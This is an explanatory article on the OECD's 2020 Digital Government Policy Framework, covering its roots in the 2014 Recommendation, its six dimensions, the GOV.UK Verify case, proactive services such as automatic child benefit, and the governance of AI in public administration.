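# The OECD Digital Government Policy Framework (2020) and its six dimensions

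## How the framework grew out of the 2014 Recommendation

The OECD Digital Government Policy Framework is a policy paper that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in October 2020. It describes a mature digital government along six dimensions. Such a government is digital by design, data-driven, open by default, user-driven and proactive, and it serves as a platform for its own agencies. Governments use the framework to plan digital reform. The OECD uses it to review countries and, through its Digital Government Index, to score them from 0 to 1.

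The framework grew out of the Recommendation on Digital Government Strategies, a more formal text that the OECD's Council adopted in July 2014. The Recommendation sets out twelve principles for running digital reform, including who should lead it, how to justify the spending and how to buy the technology. The framework describes the government that should result. Most of the differences between the two texts follow from that change of purpose.

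### Who wrote the texts, and whom they bind

The OECD's *Members and partners* page lists 38 member countries. Each country has a representative on the Council, as does the European Union, and the Council makes the organisation's decisions. The Secretariat, which has more than 3,500 staff and its headquarters in Paris, does the research and much of the drafting. The OECD's *Organisational structure* page also lists more than 300 committees and similar bodies, where national officials and other specialists work on particular subjects.

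The OECD's body for digital government is the Working Party of Senior Digital Government Officials, or E-Leaders, whose members run or oversee digital policy in their own governments. According to the *OECD E-Leaders* page on the New Zealand government's Digital.govt.nz site, the group dates from 2008 and meets every year. In November 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency hosted 60 of its members to discuss data sharing, digital identity, funding for digital projects and ways to measure what artificial intelligence does for public services (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). The E-Leaders comment on the OECD's drafts on digital government and apply the guidance in their own countries, so they help write the guidance used to assess their own work.

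The Council's Recommendations are not legally binding, unlike its Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment and expects the countries that have signed up to it (the Adherents) to do their best to carry it out. The 2014 Recommendation contains no sanction for governments that ignore it, but it instructs the OECD's Public Governance Committee, the parent body of the E-Leaders, to monitor what countries do and report to the Council. Any pressure on governments that fall behind has to come from reports, reviews and published scores.

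In a report to the Council, the OECD (2024) counted 46 Adherents as of July 2023: all 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Panama, Peru and the Russian Federation. The Council had suspended Russia's participation in OECD bodies in March 2022.

### From e-government to digital government

The Recommendation's central idea is a move from "e-government" to "digital government", though its definitions do not distinguish the two very clearly. It defines e-government as the use of information technology, especially the internet, "as a tool to achieve better government", and digital government as the use of digital technologies as an integrated part of modernising government to create public value.

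The contrast is sharper in the explanatory preface to the *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Government Strategies* (2014), where the OECD complained that many governments were still simply putting existing processes online. OECD writers now usually call this e-government.

The OECD's *Serving Citizens 2026* (2026) gives birth registration as an example of an ordinary administrative service. Under e-government, each office puts its paper form online but otherwise works as it did before. A parent enters the date, the place and the mother's details on the registry office's website, although the hospital has already recorded them, and receives a certificate. The parent then types the same details into the benefits agency's online form and attaches the certificate. Health insurance may need a third form.

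Under digital government, officials design the service around the birth rather than the form. The hospital notifies the population register electronically, the register shares what other agencies are entitled to know, and the parents get one message asking them to confirm the child's name and accept the benefit. Building the software is a smaller task than making the legal and administrative changes. Someone has to change the law so that the benefits agency may act on the register's data, someone has to decide which record is authoritative, and several ministries have to give up their own forms.

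*The OECD Digital Government Policy Framework* (Ubaldi, 2020) reports that in October 2019 the Estonian government launched a combined service for having a child. It was the first of seven "life event" services that the government wanted running by the end of 2020. The government aimed to offer them automatically, with no separate applications.

### The twelve principles and the six dimensions

In March 2012 the E-Leaders, a network of officials then called the Network on E-Government, met in Mexico, and delegates called for a policy instrument on digital government. Thirteen member countries formed a task force to draft one with the Secretariat. Seven were from Europe (Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), three from the Americas (Canada, Chile and Mexico) and three from Asia and the Pacific (Japan, Korea and New Zealand). The network discussed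 the draft in Bern in October 2013, and a public consultation ran from November 2013 to January 2014. The Council adopted the text, the first international legal instrument on digital government, on 15 July 2014.

The OECD groups the twelve principles into three pillars. The first, openness and engagement, concerns relations with the public. The second covers governance and co-ordination inside the state, and the third covers the capacities a government needs to carry out its strategy. Ubaldi states that the framework builds on the Recommendation but gives no table matching principles to dimensions. The right-hand column below is therefore an interpretation based on comparing the two texts, and has no OECD authority.

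| Pillar | Principle in the 2014 Recommendation | Nearest dimension in the 2020 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and engagement | 1. Transparency, openness and inclusiveness | Open by default; digital by design for the clause on digital divides |
| | 2. Participation in policy making and service design | User-driven; open by default |
| | 3. A data-driven culture | Data-driven public sector; open by default |
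| | 4. Risk management for security and privacy | None of its own; partly data-driven public sector |
| Governance and co-ordination | 5. Leadership and political commitment | Digital by design |
| | 6. Coherent use of technology across policy areas and levels of government | Digital by design |
| | 7. Organisational frameworks, with checks on technology spending | Digital by design; government as a platform for spending controls |
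| | 8. International co-operation | None |
| Capacities | 9. Business cases for projects | None of its own |
| | 10. Capacity to manage and monitor projects | Government as a platform for common standards; user-driven for testing with users |
| | 11. Procurement | None of its own; partly government as a platform |
| | 12. Laws and regulations that leave room for digital methods | Digital by design |

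International co-operation is the most obvious omission. Under Principle 8, governments should serve people across borders and share knowledge early. No dimension covers this, and Ubaldi mentions borders mainly to say that people who cross them will be able to choose where they use a service. Business cases also get little attention, appearing in a footnote as one example of a tool for promoting digitalisation. Procurement is one of many elements of government as a platform. Security and privacy get more space, mainly in the chapter on data, but they do not have a dimension of their own.

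Two of these four principles, business cases and procurement, are about managing money and projects. It makes sense that they became less prominent, because a description of a mature government can leave out the purchasing decisions that advice to a government in the middle of reform has to cover.

Government as a platform, by contrast, is a full dimension of the framework but grew out of only a few sub-clauses in the Recommendation. These sub-clauses, mostly under principle 10, cover avoiding duplicate systems and complying with interoperability frameworks (the common rules that let separate systems exchange and use each other's data).

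Proactiveness has no direct source in the twelve principles. The official text uses the word "anticipate" once, in the preamble, about the steps governments need to take to increase trust and well-being. It contains nothing about delivering a service before anyone asks for it. In the 2014 preface, the OECD even called for a shift away from governments anticipating what citizens and businesses need, and towards "citizens and businesses determining their own needs" and meeting them in partnership with government. Six years later, Ubaldi defined proactiveness as the ability to anticipate people's needs and respond rapidly.

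The two positions can be partly reconciled. Ubaldi keeps the 2014 idea in the user-driven dimension and wants a proactive government to give people the chance to voice their preferences. Still, proactiveness adds to the Recommendation rather than restating part of it, and the framework's claim to be based on the 2014 text is weakest here.

### From the 2017 report to publication in 2020

The Council had asked for a first progress report within three years. The E-Leaders prepared it, and the Council received it in 2017. They found that Adherents had taken important steps on broad strategy and raising awareness, but still needed firmer policy frameworks, stronger institutions and more effort to make the Recommendation known to regional and local government. The Council responded with several requests. The one that shaped the later work was for indicators to help monitor whether countries were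 putting the Recommendation into practice.

The Secretariat needed to define what the indicators would measure. It was already examining individual countries against the Recommendation in peer reviews, in which officials from other governments take part. It used good practices from those reviews, and national examples collected in the Digital Government Toolkit, to work out what a digital government should have. Trial use in country reviews and work on a first survey of governments then led to the six categories. The categories therefore summarize what reviewers and officials judged to be good practice. Neither Ubaldi nor the OECD's report to the Council describes a test of whether governments with these features deliver better results.

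The Secretariat presented the framework to the E-Leaders at their 2018 meeting in Korea. According to the OECD, that year's annual meeting took place on 30 and 31 October, with delegates from 32 member countries. The OECD (2020) published the paper almost two years later, on 7 October 2020. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had forced many public services online. The paper discusses the pandemic in its introduction and draws on it for some of its argument, although the framework predates it. Ubaldi opens by arguing that digital technology and data had played a vital part in managing the crisis where governments already had strong digital foundations.

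Barbara-Chiara Ubaldi wrote the paper as acting head of the OECD's Open and Innovative Government Division, with contributions from colleagues in the Secretariat. According to the OECD, the paper was approved together with the first results of the Digital Government Index. The document number for that approval belongs to the E-Leaders' series. The OECD classes the framework as policy guidance, not as a legal instrument, so countries do not sign it and it has even less formal force than the non-binding Recommendation it supports.

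In brief, the six dimensions are:

- **Digital by design:** leaders build digital methods into policies and services from the start.
- **Data-driven public sector:** government manages data as a strategic asset and uses it to plan, deliver and check its work.
- **Government as a platform:** public bodies share tools, standards and systems, so that each team does not have to build its own.
- **Open by default:** government opens its data and its policy making to the public, within legal limits.
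- **User-driven:** people's needs, and people themselves, shape services and policies.
- **Proactiveness:** government anticipates needs and acts with as little effort from the user as possible.

Ubaldi calls the first four dimensions "foundational" and the last two "transformational". She does not give an explicit test for sorting them, but the birth example suggests one. A benefits agency can offer parents a payment unprompted only if it may lawfully use the birth record, the record is reliable, and the agency's systems can read it. Parents never see these foundations, but they do notice that the service fits their situation and requires no form. Ubaldi also says that proactiveness builds on the other five dimensions.

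Ubaldi describes digital by design as a "strategic lever" that creates the setting in which governments can establish the other foundational dimensions. This is because shared systems and common data rules need an office with the authority to make ministries adopt them, and digital by design covers that kind of leadership and co-ordination. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026) extends this claim to all the other dimensions, including the transformational ones.

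### The 2024 review and the texts today

In its second report to the Council, in March 2024, the OECD called the framework, which had begun as a staff policy paper less than four years earlier, the "main OECD policy guidance" for helping Adherents apply the Recommendation and assess their own progress.

The Secretariat drew on evidence from 124 examples of government practice and a 2022 survey that 37 of the 46 Adherents answered. Every government that replied had a national digital strategy, and 95% had a strategy for public sector data, but only 46% had one for joining up websites, telephone lines and service counters so that people can move between them.

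The report concluded that the Recommendation remained relevant and did not need revision "at this time". The Public Governance Committee is to report again in five years. The assessment was internal to the OECD, since the Secretariat drafted the report, the E-Leaders commented on it and the committee approved it. The report also lists fourteen priorities for Adherents. Several fall under the principles that have no dimension of their own, including stronger digital security, better planning of digital investments, more strategic procurement and further international co-operation. A government that worked only from the six dimensions could easily give these too little attention.

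Latvia's government aligned its digital transformation guidelines for 2021–2027 with the framework's six dimensions and with the digital government assessment in *Going Digital in Latvia*, an OECD review of the country. After the 2017 report, the Secretariat and officials from other Adherents carried out ten full digital government reviews elsewhere, including in Argentina and Türkiye. These reviews covered every provision of the 2014 Recommendation, so it still sets the scope of a full review.

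The OECD does not appear to have revised either text since 2024. Instead, it has added separate Recommendations on access to data (2021), digital identity (2023) and human-centred administrative services (2024). The OECD's 2026 *Digital Government Outlook* keeps the same six dimensions and still presents them as building on the 2014 Recommendation.

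## What the first five dimensions mean

Ubaldi opens the chapter on each dimension with a short definition. Several of the names sound like older, narrower ideas, such as putting services online or publishing datasets, and much of the paper explains how the dimensions differ from those ideas.

### Digital by design

Digital by design means building technology into laws and services from the start. Ubaldi's definition is mostly about the authority needed to do this. It requires leadership, co-ordination and some means of enforcement, so that "digital" becomes a compulsory part of policy work rather than a matter for the IT department.

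In Portugal, the Agency for Administrative Modernisation reads draft laws, decrees and cabinet resolutions before the government approves them, and suggests changes. It may, for example, propose that an agency reuse data the state already holds, or let people log in with the national digital identity. The review could also catch a rule that claimants must bring a paper certificate of residence, which no website could remove once the law was in force. Austria seeks the same result with less central effort. Its government wrote a guide in 2012 for the lawyers who draft legislation, and Ubaldi reports that the federal e-government department now has to intervene far less often.

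"Digital by default" makes online services the preferred way of dealing with the public. Ubaldi warns against confusing it with "digital by design", because a digital default can discriminate against people who have poor internet access or struggle with the technology. She wants the website, the telephone line and the counter to run on the same digital process and offer the same quality of service. Portugal's Citizen Spots, for example, are small counters that the government set up with municipalities and the main postal company, where officials help people use online services. The counters also cover remote areas where a full government office would cost too much.

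The distinction is less clear in practice. One of Ubaldi's examples of digital by design is Norway's "Digital First Choice", under which government should communicate with citizens and businesses through online services. By her definitions, this sounds a lot like digital by default, although she also cites Norway for helping people who cannot manage alone.

According to the OECD's *Building human-centred and proactive government services in the digital age* (2026), four in ten respondents to a 2024 survey said they would still prefer to deal with government in person or on paper. Only 19 of 36 member countries had a government-wide strategy for connecting these channels with digital ones. Portugal has gone further than most with a 2024 decree-law that sets out how channels should connect, so that a person can start a service in one and continue it in another.

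### Data-driven public sector

For a public sector to be data-driven in Ubaldi's sense, officials must use data at every stage from planning to evaluation, under clear rules for its safe reuse. Holding a lot of data or employing a team of analysts is not enough. Australian hospitals, for instance, use a tool that forecasts how many emergency patients will arrive and how many beds they will need. When Ubaldi wrote, 30 hospitals were using it, and its forecasts of bed demand were 90% accurate.

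Governments find some of these uses easier than others. In the OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026), 34 of 36 countries reported government-wide initiatives to use data for monitoring and evaluating policy, but only 16 analysed how people use services.

Much of the promised benefit depends on agencies reusing each other's data. Estonia does this through X-Road, which connects more than 900 organisations and companies. X-Road transfers data securely between databases without pooling their contents. If a benefits agency needs a child's date of birth, its system sends a request to the population register. X-Road identifies who is asking, checks that the agency has authorisation, encrypts the data in transit and logs the exchange. The agency receives the date of birth, while the record stays in the register. Japan's network for exchanging personal data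 between public bodies also stores none of the data itself.

Ubaldi calls X-Road an "ingenious solution to the issue of data ownership". It solves the issue between institutions, since no ministry has to surrender its database to another, but does little to settle what people may decide about the records that describe them. Ubaldi also wants governments to help people understand, grant and revoke consent for the use of their data, which is in tension with reusing it.

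The once-only principle (people give government a piece of information once and agencies then share it) saves effort because agencies don't have to ask again. If the benefits agency needed the parents' permission for every lookup, they would again have to answer messages from each office. If the agency needs no permission, the parents' protection comes from the law, the authorisation rules and the log, with little from consent. Consent also means less when a family would lose its benefit by refusing. Ubaldi does not say which exchanges should require permission.

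Some governments are building consent tools into their shared systems so that people can authorise, monitor and withdraw from data sharing. These tools seem best suited to optional exchanges and much less suited to tax or policing. Giving people this control matters for take-up as well as in principle, since only about 52% of people in the OECD's trust survey were confident that public institutions use their personal data only for legitimate purposes.

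### Government as a platform

The phrase "government as a platform" comes from Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, who set out the idea in 2010. He compared conventional government to a vending machine that takes in taxes and dispenses services. Goodspeed Update's *Can We Implement O'Reilly's 'Government as a Platform'?* retells the comparison, in which political protest amounts to shaking the machine. O'Reilly wanted the state to build basic infrastructure that others could build on, as app developers do with Apple's and Google's phone systems. Satellites were one precedent, since only governments could afford the initial investment, but companies could then build on the resulting weather, communication and positioning systems. In *Guest post*, Maltby (2014), the British official in charge of open data at the time, called the idea one of the main intellectual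 drivers of the open data movement.

Ubaldi's definition is more modest, because the people building on the platform are government's own service teams. A team launching a new licence can take payments through GOV.UK Pay, a free British service, instead of buying or building a payment system. Ubaldi admits that the history of e-government "is littered with" shared IT. She adds everything around the software, including training, design standards, spending controls and better ways of buying from suppliers.

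Ubaldi describes two further models that build on these shared tools. One is a marketplace where companies, charities and government agencies offer public services on common standards, and people choose between them. The other is a new relationship between citizen and state, in which people take part in governing between elections. She sees a sequence that starts with the shared tools. She also says the new relationship has to come from a collective desire to renew democracy and that public servants cannot impose it.

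Ubaldi is sceptical of O'Reilly's original version, with its small core of state infrastructure. O'Reilly drew on the history of schools and healthcare that local groups created without the state. Ubaldi objects that he overlooks how limited voting, taxation and representation were at the time, so the history is a poor guide to how small a government can be now. She also doubts that a small core fits the expectation that public services reach everyone. Volunteers and companies step in when they have a strong enough motive or can make money, and government often has to act before anyone asks.

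The academic article *Digital government, open architecture, and innovation* presents a more optimistic view of markets. It argues that open standards will free governments from dependence on particular suppliers, and that more choice will drive innovation and a gradual convergence on cheaper, standard "utility" services. The British government was counting on something similar when it built GOV.UK Verify, which Ubaldi lists among the United Kingdom's common components.

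### What became of GOV.UK Verify

Verify was a shared tool through which the Government Digital Service (GDS), the British government's central digital team, wanted to give people one way of proving who they were across all online services. Users chose from competing companies, including Barclays, Experian and the Post Office. The chosen company checked the person's documents and data such as credit history, and could query passport and driving licence records through a government system. The company then issued a login. The department providing the service still had to find that person in its own files.

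The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019), a report by the body that audits government spending for Parliament, compared the programme's forecasts with its results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result or latest estimate, early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
| Success rate at the first attempt | 90% | 48% |
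| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million |

By September 2018 Verify and its predecessor programme had cost at least £154 million. GDS had expected the price of each sign-up to fall as more people joined, but too few did, and the average price of a new verification stayed above £20. The centre of government went on subsidising the departments, most of which did not pay even the subsidised bills. People could also access at least 11 of the 19 services online without Verify. The biggest customer was Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. 70% of its claimants tried to sign up through Verify, and only 38% of those succeeded.

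In October 2018 the government announced that it would stop funding Verify in March 2020. Ubaldi's paper came out seven months after that deadline and lists the service without mentioning the decision. Verify ran until 30 March 2023, when the last government service stopped using it, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd May 2023* (2023). Jones (2023), in *GOV.UK One Login*, reported for GDS that Verify had proved the identity of 10 million people by the end. Well over half of them therefore signed up after the government had decided to withdraw. Aldane (2023), in *UK government officially shuts down beleaguered Verify ID service*, attributes the closure partly to trouble with registration, low user numbers and the decision of key departments to build their own systems.

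This is bad evidence for the marketplace. Users could choose between competing companies, but the cheap utility did not appear. The best defence is that the mechanism needs volume, which Verify lacked in its early years, and that the contracts GDS signed in late 2018 did lower the price. But departments had little reason to supply it while the service worked so poorly for their users.

The shared tool has done better without the marketplace. The government built Verify's successor, GOV.UK One Login, itself and uses private firms as contractors. One of them, iProov, has a three-year contract worth up to £45 million, according to Telecompaper's *iProov wins GBP 45 mln ID verification contract for One Login service*. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer, a minister reported 227 connected services and more than 15 million proven identities (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2026).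 Jadhav (2026), in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*, reported more than 23 million users by September.

Ubaldi's advice to start with shared tools looks sound, although one of her examples tried to do both at once. Verify also shows that having a common component proves little if departments do not use it.

### Open by default

Ubaldi defines a government as open by default when it makes its data and its policy-making processes, including algorithms, available for the public to engage with. For example, a transport ministry opens its data when it posts its accident figures online. To open its policy making as well, it would have to explain how it decides which roads to repair, release any scoring formula it uses, and let people challenge the plan before it is final. Under older transparency policies, governments mostly released information in response to requests.

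Mexico's government gave the public more say in which datasets it released. In 2015 it published a fixed list and let people vote on it. In a later exercise, people could also suggest datasets of their own. The OECD found that only 8 of 35 OECD countries require regular consultation on their open data plans.

The difficult part of the definition is its last clause, which limits openness to what existing legislation allows and balances it against the national and public interest. Some limits are needed, for example to keep medical records private, but the clause also leaves old secrecy laws as they are, and the government doing the balancing may have something to hide. In 2025, average availability as open data was 73% for the geospatial datasets that the OECD considers most valuable, but 17% for records of gifts and hospitality, 14% for senior officials' declarations of assets, and 9% for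 their declarations of interests. Privacy probably explains some of the gap, since declarations of assets contain personal information, but the less available records are also the ones most likely to embarrass the people who decide what to publish.

Another objection, found in academic writing on open government, is that transparency policies focused on accountability and corruption reveal a government's mistakes but miss most of what it does well, so greater openness can leave the public with too bleak a picture. The best reply is probably Ubaldi's broader version of openness, in which public bodies learn from failures as well as successes, give officials safe spaces for raising concerns, and work with outsiders on solutions. That might change how officials treat a published failure, but newspapers and opposition parties need not treat it the same way.

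### User-driven

User-centred design lets people's needs shape services. The user-driven dimension adds inclusive ways for people to help shape those services themselves. A user-centred team interviews claimants, watches them fill in a form and rewrites the question that confuses them, but the team decides what to build. In a user-driven process, the claimants would help decide whether there should be a form at all, and would stay involved while the service runs and when it changes. Ubaldi acknowledges that this takes extra time and that governments will have to accept "a shift in the balance of power".

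Her practical advice does not go quite as far as the definition. The tools she recommends most, user research and service design, belong to user-centred work. One of her examples is a 2020 consultation on a youth policy for Canada, in which young people could answer questions, join online discussions and post videos. She doesn't mention them having any say over the final text. Mexico's exercise on datasets comes closer to the definition, although she discusses it under openness.

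Ubaldi also argues that governments "inherently become more inclusive" as they make services more accessible by being user-driven. But in the OECD's 2025 survey, only 11 of 36 countries had targeted ways of involving people who cannot read, 11 had them for asylum seekers or refugees, 12 for indigenous communities and 14 for people on low incomes. People who answer online consultations are likely to have time, a good connection and some confidence in dealing with officials. If they drive the design, the service may improve most for people who were already coping. The Netherlands has tried to reach the others through a long-running partnership that hands out refurbished devices, runs a free helpline and staffs physical information points.

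A reader commenting on Jones's post about One Login said they had none of the documents needed to register for the tax authority's online services, because they did not drive or travel abroad and had stopped work in 2012. They complained of being treated like a criminal for a legal way of life. GDS replied that it was developing a route that needed no photo ID and hoped to have it running later that year. Only 12 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey require or recommend testing services with users before and after launch, so elsewhere a problem like this may well go unnoticed until someone complains.

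## Proactiveness and the place of artificial intelligence

A proactive government meets people's needs before they apply. Ubaldi contrasts "pull" services, where people have to find the right office and ask, with "push" services, which government offers without being asked. Her models are Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, which analyse the data their users generate to anticipate what they will want. As services improve in this way, she expects government to become increasingly "invisible".

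Examples of proactiveness in the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) range from timely reminders to pre-filled forms to benefits that arrive automatically. The OECD's main argument for proactiveness is fairness. People who face language barriers, are under stress or have never heard of a benefit may apply too late or not at all, so a system that waits for applications favours those who are good at dealing with government. Reaching everyone costs more, and budgets have to allow for it.

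Ubaldi uses "proactiveness" more loosely than her definition suggests, to include asking users for feedback and giving them real-time information through apps. Two of her four national examples, a communications strategy in Colombia and online training courses in Brazil, do not meet a need before someone asks.

### An automatic child benefit, step by step

The earlier example of a child's birth, which showed how digital government differs from e-government, also shows what automatic payment involves. The details would vary between countries.

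1. The hospital notifies the population register of the birth, giving the date, the place and the mother's identity number.
2. The register creates a record for the child and links it to the parents and their address.
3. The register sends the benefits agency the few details it needs: the child's date of birth, the identity numbers of the child and parents, and where they live.
4. The agency's system checks whether the family lives in the country, which parent should receive the money and how many other children they have. If the benefit depends on income, the system also queries the tax authority.
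5. If the family meets every condition, the system approves the payment. If something is unclear, for example because the parents live apart, the case goes to an official.
6. The agency pays, and sends the parents a notice that lists the data it used and explains how to correct them.

The software applies the rules in step 5, but the legislature wrote them and the agency is responsible for the result. If the law requires parents to apply, the legislature has to change it before the agency can act without an application.

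Proactiveness builds on the other five dimensions, and most of them are easy to see here. Digital by design covers the change in the law. A data-driven public sector keeps the register accurate, and government as a platform provides the shared systems for exchanging data and making payments. User-driven design should reveal early that separated parents need a say in who receives the money. Openness is harder to see because the payment would go through just as smoothly if the rules were secret, but it matters when a parent wants to know why no money came.

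The shared systems are often the weak point. The OECD found that in countries with a national data-sharing system, an average of only 63% of central government institutions and 58% of subnational ones use it. If the benefits agency doesn't use it, the parents still have to fill in forms.

If the register still lists the family at an old address abroad, the system treats them as living outside the country and pays nothing. A parent who had applied would normally receive a refusal, with reasons and a way to appeal. Because nobody applied, the parents may never learn that they missed a payment unless the agency also writes to the families it excludes. The agency may also wrongly pay a parent who has left the household and later demand the money back.

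Correcting the agency's copy would not be enough, because the health insurer and the school may have taken the same address from the register. Someone has to correct the register itself and alert every agency that relied on it. This is a hidden drawback of the once-only principle. Asking for an address three times is tedious, but it gives the family three chances to notice a mistake. An automatic service therefore still needs an ordinary application route for people it misses.

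### Artificial intelligence in the 2020 paper

None of these six steps needs artificial intelligence (AI). Reliable records and fixed rules are enough. Still, it is under proactiveness that Ubaldi gives AI its largest role, and elsewhere she mentions it only briefly:

- **Digital by design:** AI and blockchain are examples of emerging technologies with "significant disruptive potential", which governments should consider from the start when they design policies and services.
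- **Data-driven public sector:** a British example mentions a commission to the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence to explore how machine learning and other techniques could aid decisions.
- **Open by default:** the definition covers algorithms, although Ubaldi does not mention AI by name.
- **Proactiveness:** AI could alert civil servants when data about their users change, so that they can adjust a service without searching through reports. Ubaldi also presents AI and machine learning as one path to the "next generation of public services".

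For background, Ubaldi refers readers to *State of the art in the use of emerging technologies in the public sector*, a working paper that she and several colleagues wrote for the OECD in 2019.

The 2020 paper never uses the words "bias", "error", "appeal" or "oversight". Ubaldi does say that safeguards on data ethics, protection and consent must be in place before officials share what they learn about users, and she praises New Zealand's Data Ethics Advisory Group, whose seven independent experts advise the government on new uses of data. But these safeguards mostly concern whether government may use the data, so they do little for people when a system draws the wrong conclusion about them from data it was allowed to use.

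AI is a small part of a paper about the whole of government, so some gaps are understandable. This gap is harder to excuse in the chapter on proactiveness, where *The OECD Digital Government Policy Framework* recommends acting on predictions about people who have not asked for anything.

### Estonia's life events and Finland's AuroraAI

Ubaldi's two main examples of proactive services were both unfinished. Of the seven life-event services planned in Estonia, she describes only the one for having a child as operating, less than three months before the government's deadline. Services for the death of a relative, marriage, retirement and military service were next. However, the government had created a legal basis through a regulation that requires authorities to use information they already hold to build services that run automatically.

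Finland's more ambitious AuroraAI programme aimed to connect public and other services through a network of AI applications, so that someone going through a life event would find the relevant services together. Users would create a "digital twin", a profile of their situation, and manage its data themselves. The system would also look for patterns in anonymised profiles to improve later services.

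AuroraAI's design partly answers worries about surveillance, because the user manages the profile. But it weakens the fairness argument, because a person who never applies for benefits seems unlikely to build a digital twin. The programme could therefore have ended up anticipating the needs of people who were already well organised.

Ubaldi gives no results for either project, so the projects are evidence of what governments hoped to do in 2020. Neither is among the four examples of AI in proactive services that the OECD chose for its 2026 outlook. The example closest to the original idea is a Korean pilot in which an automated system telephones people who may be vulnerable, such as older people living alone. It analyses their answers for signs of risk and alerts a human to follow up. In Luxembourg, profiling helps employment advisers judge what support a jobseeker is likely to need. Spain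 uses AI to predict how forest fires will behave. The French example, a tool for comparing language models, is not a proactive service.

### Profiling and errors at scale

The main objection to proactiveness is that anticipating needs requires profiling people. This hardly applies to the child benefit, because the entitlement follows from a birth that the state has to record anyway. But no register records who is about to become lonely or lose a job. Government has to infer such needs from patterns, and Ubaldi wants it to analyse people's "demographics, opinions, needs, desires and lifestyles".

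Ubaldi's comparison with the technology companies is weak here. Taxpayers who dislike a tax authority's guesses cannot switch to another one, as Amazon's customers can switch to another shop. The state can also fine people and demand money back. Ubaldi notes that governments do not need to attract customers, but only to argue that satisfaction still matters for trust. Officials who assemble a profile to offer help could later use it to find suspects, and she does not discuss how to prevent this.

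In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay large sums. It selected claims for checking with a risk-scoring system that counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Harsh repayment rules and the officials who enforced them also did much of the damage. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

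This was fraud control rather than a proactive service, and the parents had applied for the benefit, but the technique is much the same. A system scores people from their records, and officials act on the score. A faulty score affects every file the system processes, not just the files that one prejudiced official handles.

Better safeguards on data and consent, one reply to the objection, would not have been enough in the Dutch case. An accurate record of someone's nationality can still be a bad reason to suspect them, and consent offers little protection to parents who need the benefit. By 2026 the OECD was more direct about the danger than Ubaldi had been. It warned that proactive services built on skewed data may harm people, and called for human oversight and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

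Another response is transparency. The Netherlands created a public register of government algorithms because of concern about the tax authority's system. Each entry gives details such as the algorithm's purpose and whom to contact. The OECD's outlook gives the number of algorithms as more than 600 in one chapter and more than 1,300 in another, perhaps because the figures date from different times.

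A register helps journalists, researchers and members of parliament find systems worth investigating, but it is much less useful to a parent who wants to know whether an algorithm scored their claim, and why. French law comes closer to meeting that need by requiring public bodies to disclose and explain algorithm-driven decisions to the people affected. In Canada, federal departments must complete and publish an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into service, which could catch some faults before they harm anyone.

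How much protection people need depends largely on the consequences of a prediction. If the Korean system wrongly flags someone as at risk, that person gets an unnecessary call. If it misses someone, they are about as well off as before, provided that officials still look for people at risk themselves. But a family wrongly flagged for fraud can lose its income. In that case, the objection seems decisive unless an official independently reviews the evidence and the family can appeal before it has to pay.

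### What the OECD added later

The OECD has since dealt with AI in separate guidance. Its working paper *Governing with Artificial Intelligence: Are governments ready?* lists higher productivity, more responsive services and stronger accountability as expected benefits. A full report with the same main title followed in 2025. It analyses 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. Dorner (2025) listed these functions in a presentation for the OECD, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. They include tax administration, public procurement, policy evaluation, law enforcement and justice.

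The OECD's Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government has three parts. *Enablers* are what make adoption possible, namely governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships outside government. *Guardrails* limit the risks through laws, guidance, risk assessments, audits and oversight bodies. *Engagement* means involving the public, civil servants and the users of a service. The enablers overlap heavily with the six dimensions of the 2020 framework, while the guardrails cover much of what Ubaldi left out.

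The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, a chapter of the 2026 outlook, shows how far governments had progressed with AI. Its figures cover 2023 and 2024 and come from a survey of 36 member countries, which did not include Germany or the United States.

| What governments reported | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in at least one area of government | 35 (97%) |
| AI training for public servants | 32 (89%) |
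| An institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector | 30 (83%) |
| Central help with buying AI | 21 (58%) |
| Compulsory risk assessment before deployment | 14 (39%) |
| Audits after deployment | 11 (31%) |
| Any assessment of the impact of a government use of AI | 10 (28%) |
| A way for citizens to give feedback or complain | 8 (22%) |
| An open register of algorithms | 6 (17%) |

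A country needs only one use of AI in one area to count towards the 97%. Use was most common in internal processes (86%) and public services (75%), and much rarer in policymaking (36%) and oversight (33%). Some systems operate on a large scale. Iceland's chatbot Askur handles 90% of citizens' correspondence, and Brazil's Alice, which checks public purchasing for fraud and errors, analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions in 2023 and triggered 203 audits.

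The numbers fall sharply towards the bottom of the table, which lists the measures that would help someone a system had treated wrongly. Half of the governments told the OECD that they adopt AI based on evidence that it could improve efficiency or save money, but only 28% had assessed the impact of even one use. The OECD questions what evidence the rest were relying on.

Some of these figures have probably improved. Most provisions of the European Union's AI Act did not yet apply during the survey period, and several governments have since tightened their rules. Australia, for instance, now requires agencies to complete an impact assessment for certain uses of AI.

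### AI agents

During the survey period, 64% of the countries used generative AI, mostly for low-risk work such as drafting, summarising and searching for information. AI agents can also take actions within their permissions, such as looking up information in several databases, sending a case to the right office, starting a payment or updating a record.

The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares definitions of "AI agents" and "agentic AI". According to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD blog post about the paper, an AI agent uses tools to pursue a goal with some autonomy. Agentic AI generally means several agents that divide up a complex task and work on it together for longer, with little human supervision. The post also reports that nearly half of respondents on Stack Overflow, a website for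 programmers, use agents or plan to, although developers see room for improvement in security, privacy and accuracy.

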